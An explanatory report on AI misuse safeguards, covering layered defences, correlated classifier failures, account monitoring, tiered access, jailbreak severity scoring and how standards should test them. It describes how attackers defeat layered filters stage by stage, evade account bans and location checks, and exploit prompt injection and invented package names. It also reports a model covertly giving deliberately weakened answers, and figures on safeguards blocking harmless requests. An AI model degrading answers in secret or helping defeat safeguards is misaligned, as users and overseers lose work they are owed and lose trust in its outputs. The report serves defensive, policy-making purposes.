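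Permission to decline helps some models much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 invented microbes and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models still made up a classification in 33.6% of responses, with rates from 0.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 did so in only 2.5% of its responses, yet it answered 44% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. Recognizing an invented name when "NA" is an option seems much easier than judging whether a vaguely recalled fact is correct.

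Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five recent models invent software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist, and the best result was about the same as the best from 2024. GPT-5.4 Mini invented the highest proportion of the packages it mentioned, but it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, mainly because it refused 31.5% of the prompts. When it didn't refuse, about 3.1% of its responses contained an invented package, close to the worst model's 3.4% of all responses.

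### Looking the answer up

Retrieval lets a system answer without relying on the model's memory. The software searches a database or the web, puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and asks the model to answer from them. Retrieval suits the facts that Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers, because a fact that appeared once in the training data may be easy to find in a search. They note that even a database built only from the training data can help, since it stores a title exactly, which a neural network may not do.

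Errors remain because both the search and the model can fail. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the system then answers about 86 correctly from its sources and misreports the source for four or five. For the other ten, it has to abstain or rely on the model's memory. A better search engine would find the right passage for more questions, but only a more faithful model or a check on its answers would reduce the misreports.

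Models sometimes add claims that aren't in the source they were given, even when told to use nothing else. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this must happen, because a program could compare the answer with the source and reject any claim the source doesn't support. OpenAI reported that it had reduced this kind of error in GPT-4 more than errors made without a source. The remaining errors look like an engineering problem, though a hard one when another model has to judge whether the source supports a claim.

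A citation check can catch only some of the errors in legal research. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented cases. A tool that looks up every citation in a database of judgments would have caught those cases. It would not flag a real case cited for something the court never decided, because finding that error requires reading the judgment. It would also not flag a case that a later court has overturned, unless the database records the later decision.

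Retrieval also introduces errors from its sources, and web pages can contain planted instructions like those used to hijack agents. Checking that something exists can fail too when someone has a reason to defeat the check. For example, a coding tool can look up each package before installing it to catch names the model invented, but this stops working for a name once an attacker publishes malicious code under it.

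## What layering safeguards adds

None of the methods covered so far is reliable on its own, so developers combine them, an approach called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. The slices are training, checks on the running product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist harm and recover from it.

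The nuclear industry has used this approach more than any other. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that the layers protecting a reactor must be independent, so that one cause can't defeat several at once. For example, a plant operator may buy safety equipment from different manufacturers in case one design has an undiscovered fault. Adding identical spares works less well for AI. A spare pump is useful because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but a second copy of a classifier will miss the same jailbreak as the first.

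### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose an attack has to pass three layers that each miss 5% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss is 0.05³, or 0.0125% (one attempt in 8,000).

Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts, and that they fail independently in the rest. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for two barriers that extends easily to three:

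P(all fail) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Here *q* is the share of attempts that exploit the shared weakness, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the layers' separate miss rates. The combined miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%, which is about 80 times the rate without the shared weakness. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to 1.00%, while halving *q* would lower it to 0.51%.

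Extra layers also block more harmless requests, because any one of them can stop a request. Three layers that each block 1% of harmless requests will together block nearly 3% if their mistakes are independent.

### Why safeguards fail together

Many safeguards are themselves language models, trained on much the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The paper offers overlapping training data as one explanation. Forecasting is very different from spotting weapons requests, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model from another company provides an independent check.

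Layered safeguards are more likely to fail together when they use the same underlying model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so these shared failures may become more common.

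Training methods can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended and judges which of seven conditions might make each method fail. Training on human feedback and training on AI feedback share almost all their failure conditions. For instance, both adjust a pretrained model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The methods with the most distinct weaknesses tend to be expensive or unproven. These judgments come from reasoning, not experiments, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory.

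An operator can also weaken its own layers by telling attackers which one blocked them. Suppose each of three layers lets through one in 20 variations of a request. An attacker who learns only that a request failed will need 8,000 tries on average to get past all three. If the attacker learns which layer blocked each try, and can keep whatever got past the earlier layers, about 60 tries are enough. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence. Giving the same refusal message whichever layer blocks the request makes such attacks harder.

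### What combinations achieve in tests

Combining safeguards usually helps. In Anthropic's red-teaming, for instance, adding classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past refusal training. Different kinds of classifier can also compensate for each other's errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that a simple statistical classifier and a neural network shared only 23% of their errors on one dataset.

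*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much protection different pairs of checks provide. The pairs were tested on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a fixed list of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Share missed by each alone | Share both would miss if independent | Share both missed |
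|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Adding a second language model as a judge halved the misses rather than cutting them by nine tenths. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A layer's score when tested alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud services lowered the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

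Yang claims only that the test detected no link between the rules and the judges, not that they are independent. Nobody in the test adapted an attack to the checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cases they weren't written for. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't, so the judge's value depends on whether a competent person is there to review them.

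Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older open-weight models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. On the less resistant model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 3% of the time with a separate classifier that judged requests and answers. Of the other six safeguards, one lowered the rate to 65% and five made no clear difference. Against a different kind of attack, the classifier let through 19% of attempts. The other six safeguards therefore added little to the classifier, and its effectiveness depended on the kind of attack.

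Testing the layers separately also overestimated how well they would work together. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to judge, more attacks got through the full stack than the separate results predicted. The full stack refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A developer therefore needs to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

All these figures count test prompts, not crimes or accidents. Bengio and colleagues report important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too fast for anyone to test them under realistic conditions. A blocked attacker may also switch to another company's model or a downloaded one and still cause the harm, while the first operator records a success.

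### Checks on accounts and people

A person seeking dangerous help can spread a request over many conversations that each look harmless. Account-level detection looks for patterns across an account's conversations over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives the example of a user systematically gathering what a bioweapon would require without triggering the filter on any single prompt. It adds that abusive patterns are hard to define without flagging honest research or invading users' privacy.

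Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how an operator can warn a user who keeps making requests that a filter blocks, temporarily reduce their access or ban their account. The value of a ban depends on how easily the user can open another account. Suppose 1% of an attacker's attempts succeed and the operator bans an account after five blocked requests. Each account then gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, so they need about 20 accounts on average. Opening that many is easy if each account requires only an email address, but hard if each requires a verified identity.

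Identity checks have their own weaknesses. Frontier Model Forum notes that people can get around location checks by using a VPN to disguise where they are connecting from. When a government order in June 2026 required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. Someone else may also be using a verified account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through business customers' stolen credentials, which is hard to spot without watching for abnormal activity.

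Some operators also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which may show a plan that isn't apparent in the answer. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, so developers can't assume this layer will remain as effective as it is now.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, help developers find jailbreaks before criminals do. Anthropic's bounty for Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. It promised to start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

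Fixing a jailbreak quickly shortens the time attackers can use it, but the developer has to learn of it first, and attackers have a strong incentive to keep it secret. Account monitoring may reveal the jailbreak by detecting the harmful use that follows.

### One model, two levels of access

A developer can also give trusted people a version with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, and its classifiers pass most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity restrictions, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology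 and chemistry restrictions but keep those on cybersecurity.

The arrangement lets the system treat a defender and a criminal differently even when both type the same request, which no text filter can do. It also lets the developer lift only the restrictions that would block a user's work. Anthropic has kept the arrangement, and its *Covered Models* lists a third pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. But selecting trusted users is itself a safeguard that can fail. A trusted organisation may employ a dishonest person or lose its credentials, and the attacker would then face fewer layers than an ordinary user.

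Monitoring people reduces their privacy. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including those of business customers who could previously have theirs deleted immediately. It said it needed the data to find attacks that span many requests and would not use it for training. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use of them.

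Anthropic plans to let business customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems will search the records for misuse and send any warnings to the customer, with no review by Anthropic's staff. This should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the customer is misusing the model. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the public models without storing any records of their use. Live classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic gives up the stored records it had called necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

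Tiered access also excludes people. An independent researcher may have as good a reason as a large company to use the stronger version, but no institution to vouch for them. Everyone outside the trusted group depends on the developer to set the limits fairly and disclose them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

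Hiding a block makes it harder for attackers to work around, but it may also lead an honest researcher to trust a bad answer. An operator can avoid much of this conflict by always telling users when it has restricted an answer, without revealing which check was responsible.

### Measures outside the model

The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining technical safeguards with measures in the wider world, partly because the two should fail for different reasons. It also expects capable models to become cheaper to build and obtain, until some are available without any safeguards. A barrier outside the model still works in that case, because it doesn't depend on which model the attacker used.

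Screening DNA orders is an example. Laboratories often buy made-to-order DNA from companies that can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. A jailbreak that works on a chatbot doesn't help get an order past these checks. Suppose screening catches four in five of the dangerous projects that get past the three layers in the earlier example, independently of how they did so. The total failure rate would fall from 1.01% to about 0.2%, whereas a much more accurate fourth layer with the shared weakness would barely change it. The protection depends on how many suppliers screen their orders, and it doesn't cover projects that don't need to buy DNA.

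In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix vulnerable software before anyone attacks it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. If an organisation takes two weeks to patch such a flaw, an attacker with a similar model has nearly all of that time to exploit it. Giving defenders the stronger model first can help them find and repair flaws earlier. A repair protects against every attacker, including one running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, but only on machines whose owners install it.

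## How the findings should shape standards and guidance

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, in response to a single reported jailbreak, the US government placed both models under export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology. It ordered the company to block access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Officials and the company then had to decide how serious the jailbreak was, but they had no agreed way to measure it.

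### What the two sides have said about the suspension

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The company later linked the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

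Anthropic considers the jailbreak minor, partly because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, on a disputed claim about its own product. The tests cover only the examples in the Amazon report, so they can't rule out that the technique would have unlocked something worse.

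The government's public account is much less detailed. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that the government worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. The statement confirms that the two sides cooperated, but not that officials came to share Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the retrained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organisations.

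Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the safeguards were already strong when the government acted, and an outsider can't tell how much improvement the government required before lifting the order. FAR.AI's independent tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but those tests don't establish how dangerous this narrower jailbreak was.

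Customers had no way to prepare for the decision. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by InfoCom, points out that buying a model through several cloud companies offers no protection when a government restricts the model's developer.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Software companies rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a severity from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had scoring systems too, but the industry hadn't agreed on one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, uses this formula:

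score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. A jailbreak that worked perfectly on every subject, but on only one of the ten models, would score 6.65. That ranking makes sense for finding weaknesses that many companies share, but it would mislead a government if the one model were far more dangerous than the other nine.

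On 30 June Anthropic proposed four different criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
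- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors can raise the result if it seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational.

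Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the Amazon technique would also have scored at or near zero. The scale would not have ended the dispute with the government, but the two sides could have argued specifically about which tools count as already available.

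Measuring a jailbreak's severity against available tools is right for judging how much it adds to the danger in the world, but wrong for judging whether a company's safeguards work. If a careless company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a careful company's model becomes less severe by this measure, because attackers could use the careless company's model instead. A standard therefore also needs a separate measure of the effort it takes to break a company's safeguards.

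The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of the framework, an industry draft for cybersecurity jailbreaks, in November 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, it kept the four ideas but renamed three of them capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The Forum called it an initial release, planned to test it on different jailbreaks, and invited comments until 21 December. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so these companies are overseeing the development of a framework that would grade their own products.

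A separate US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government rate the models themselves. NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as regulators already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The two scales could work together, so that a jailbreak of a model at the highest hazard level would call for a faster response than the same jailbreak of a harmless one.

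### What current documents require

Most of the main documents tell developers to manage risk but don't set a level of protection that a tester could check.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Those who sign promise mitigations robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they release the model. They must also report the mitigations' limitations to the EU's AI Office. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, drew mainly on this chapter to write an example of the document a developer would produce, using an imaginary company and combining sample wording with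 placeholders to fill in.

Article 50 of the AI Act legally requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marking methods must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The first draft of the accompanying code of practice on marking, from December 2025, called for combining several kinds of mark because no single technique was good enough.

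CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. A vague clause in one of these standards would do more damage than one in voluntary guidance, because it would give legal protection to companies using a safeguard that nobody had properly tested.

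NIST's documents are voluntary. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev et al., 2025) gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary, and its guidance on managing the misuse of foundation models reached a second draft in January 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify compliance. Certification covers a company's procedures, so it doesn't show that any model resists attack. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, has tried to connect procedures with attack resistance by mapping jailbreak test results to the records and decisions that the standard calls for.

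The UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. A developer following them states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, gathers evidence, plans further checks to run after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. The principles come closest to a proper test plan, though the developer still chooses the target.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, from July 2026, lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. Other developers already defend against all of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments require the standard when they buy AI systems.

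| Document | How it treats the attacker | Who sets the pass mark | What it concedes about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose code, safety chapter | Names kinds of attack, with no budget | The developer | Developers must report limitations |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Not specified | Nobody | Robust only as far as feasible |
| NIST taxonomy | Classifies attackers by goal, access and knowledge | Nobody | Discusses the limits of known defences |
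| ISO/IEC 42001 | Left to the organisation | The organisation | Left to the organisation |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | The developer describes the attacker | The developer | The developer must argue that its evidence is enough |
| Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* | Recommends a threat model | The developer | Describes weaknesses of filtering, unlearning and refusal training |
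| Minimal Standard | Uses known, public techniques | FAR.AI | Passing does not certify that a model is secure |

The industry's own report is among the most open about limits. In it, the Frontier Model Forum accepts, for example, that developers may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort and that filtering shouldn't be used alone. These documents are better at admitting limits than at stating how much protection remains despite them. The Minimal Standard is the only document in the table that sets a common bar, and FAR.AI has no power to enforce it.

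### Requirements that follow from the evidence

A rule about deliberate misuse should specify the attacker and the attacker's budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking within one attempt in its chemical weapons test. If attempts were independent, someone with 50 of them would succeed at least once about half the time. The same model could pass or fail depending on how many attempts the attacker gets, which most rules leave out. The budget should cover attempts, money, and expert time, and the rule should also state whether the attacker can fine-tune the model or see how the safeguards work.

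Testers also have to adapt their attacks, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked almost perfect in fixed tests. A fixed list is still useful as a quick first check, since a model that fails it needs no further testing. The final test should cover the complete system, because a faulty connection between safeguards can undo all of them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends also testing the parts separately, which makes it easier to find the one that failed.

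Every figure for blocked attacks needs a matching figure for blocked harmless requests. Anthropic's announcement of the new Fable 5 classifier gave the 99% block rate but no number for the extra false alarms, so readers can't judge how much the fix affected legitimate users. An average over all users isn't enough either, because it can hide a high rate of false alarms for one profession, such as biologists. In cybersecurity, the people who lose access may be defenders, and Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) accordingly tells companies to weigh the benefits to them. Rules on false statements should likewise limit both wrong answers and refusals, because a model can meet a limit on wrong answers alone by declining every question.

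Test results should have a fixed expiry date, so that developers must retest even when they would prefer not to. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within about three weeks of launch and rewrote its biology safeguards within about two months, so a certificate issued at launch would soon have been out of date. Attacks change too, especially once somebody publishes a working jailbreak. NIST recommends continuous testing and updates for this reason.

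Open-weight models need separate rules, because classifiers and account monitoring don't restrict someone running a downloaded copy. Before release, the developer should give testers the weights and a realistic fine-tuning budget to try to remove the safeguards. The developer should then compare the modified model's capabilities with those of models people can already download.

Rules should generally set the goal and leave the technique open. If a rule written in early 2025 had required the best classifiers of the time, it would have locked in a design that needed far more computation than the one Anthropic had developed about a year later. Rules that name a technique can also use the wrong measure, as a rule against poisoning would if it required a fixed percentage of training data to be clean.

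In some cases, a standard should require a specific technique because the technique itself provides the guarantee. If a bank wants an assistant that can't pay an unknown account without approval, the rule should require software outside the model to enforce that limit. Measuring how often the model refuses such payments would be a poor substitute.

Finally, no rule should require a guarantee that theorems or known limits make impossible. Nobody can promise that a general-purpose chatbot will resist every possible prompt while staying useful, that a text watermark will survive any amount of rewriting, or that a detector will identify every machine-written essay without also flagging essays that students wrote themselves. A company under such a rule can only break it, interpret it so loosely that it has no effect, or stop offering the product. Rule-makers can still require guarantees that the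 mathematics supports, such as a stated differential privacy limit or a valid signature on a provenance record.

### Rewriting a weak clause

Consider a standard that contains this sentence: "The provider shall prevent jailbreaks." Read literally, every general-purpose model on the market probably fails it. Read loosely, a developer could comply by adding one filter. A testable version for a hosted model might read as follows, with invented numbers that a regulator would need to set for each kind of harm:

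A standard should require five independent teams to attack the complete system before release. Each team should have 200 hours of expert time, $10,000 of model use, ordinary customer accounts and a description of the safeguards, and should adapt its attacks to what it learns. The system would fail the test if any team found a jailbreak that obtained correct and usable answers to more than half of 50 unpublished requests in any domain listed in the standard's annex. It would also fail if it blocked more than 0.5% of harmless requests in a sample of ordinary traffic, or more than 5% in a sample from professionals in those domains. The provider should have to publish the results, including the hours and attempts used. The results should expire after six months, or 30 days after the provider changes the model or its safeguards, whichever comes first.

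The 30 days let a developer fix a newly reported jailbreak at once. If any change cancelled the approval immediately, the developer might leave a known weakness in place until it could arrange another test. The words "correct and usable" are needed because a jailbroken model may give a detailed answer that doesn't work.

Passing this test would still be modest evidence. Suppose a similar team has a probability *p* of breaking the system within 200 hours. The chance that five teams all fail is (1 − *p*)^5, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.45. The result is therefore compatible with a 45% chance that a sixth team would succeed. To lower that figure below 10%, a regulator would need 29 teams to fail. A report of a pass should state that five teams with 200 hours each found no qualifying jailbreak, and a standard should forbid the developer to call the system "jailbreak-proof" on that basis.

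A large company can afford a thousand hours of expert testing, but that much would strain a small one. The clause should therefore apply only to models that could do serious harm if their safeguards failed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar sequence, in which developers first measure models' dangerous capabilities and then assess mitigations for those that cross a threshold.

### Objections

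Writing limits into a rule may give companies an excuse to do too little. Under Article 50, for example, a company with a fragile watermark can argue that a stronger one wasn't feasible. A company with weak safeguards could cite NIST's announcement that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust, but that claim doesn't determine how cheap a jailbreak should be. In FAR.AI's tests, two companies' models withstood the attacks that cheaply broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the developers of the broken models can't claim that resisting those attacks was impossible. A numerical requirement makes that comparison part of the rule. Regulators may still set the number too low, especially since much of the expertise is in the companies they regulate, so they should at least publish how they chose it.

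Fixed minimum standards also go out of date. Version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard uses a base set of popular jailbreak techniques, which developers can train their models against. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI plans to keep raising the standard, and a legislature can allow for this by fixing the procedure in law and leaving the attack list and numbers to an agency that revises them on a set schedule. Testers can also keep their questions secret, as Gray Swan does to keep them out of training data. But if the standard changes, scores from different years aren't comparable unless someone retests the older models, and if the test is secret, a developer can't check it for mistakes.

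Publishing results may also help attackers, because a public ranking shows them which model to try first. That risk is smaller when the attacks use public material. FAR.AI says that some of its working jailbreaks used parts that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes with a web search. A determined attacker can also find a weak model by trying several, which a hospital choosing a supplier usually can't do. Publishing the score, the budget and the kind of attack gives the hospital what it needs without revealing the prompts. FAR.AI also deliberately withheld some attacks.

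The working jailbreak itself should go to the developer first. Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is public. Early publication can therefore make the same jailbreak more severe. A disclosure deadline is still necessary, because a company that can keep a report secret forever has less reason to fix the problem. Developers of open-weight models cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication is useful only if they also warn those who would have to deal with the consequences, such as companies whose software the model can attack.
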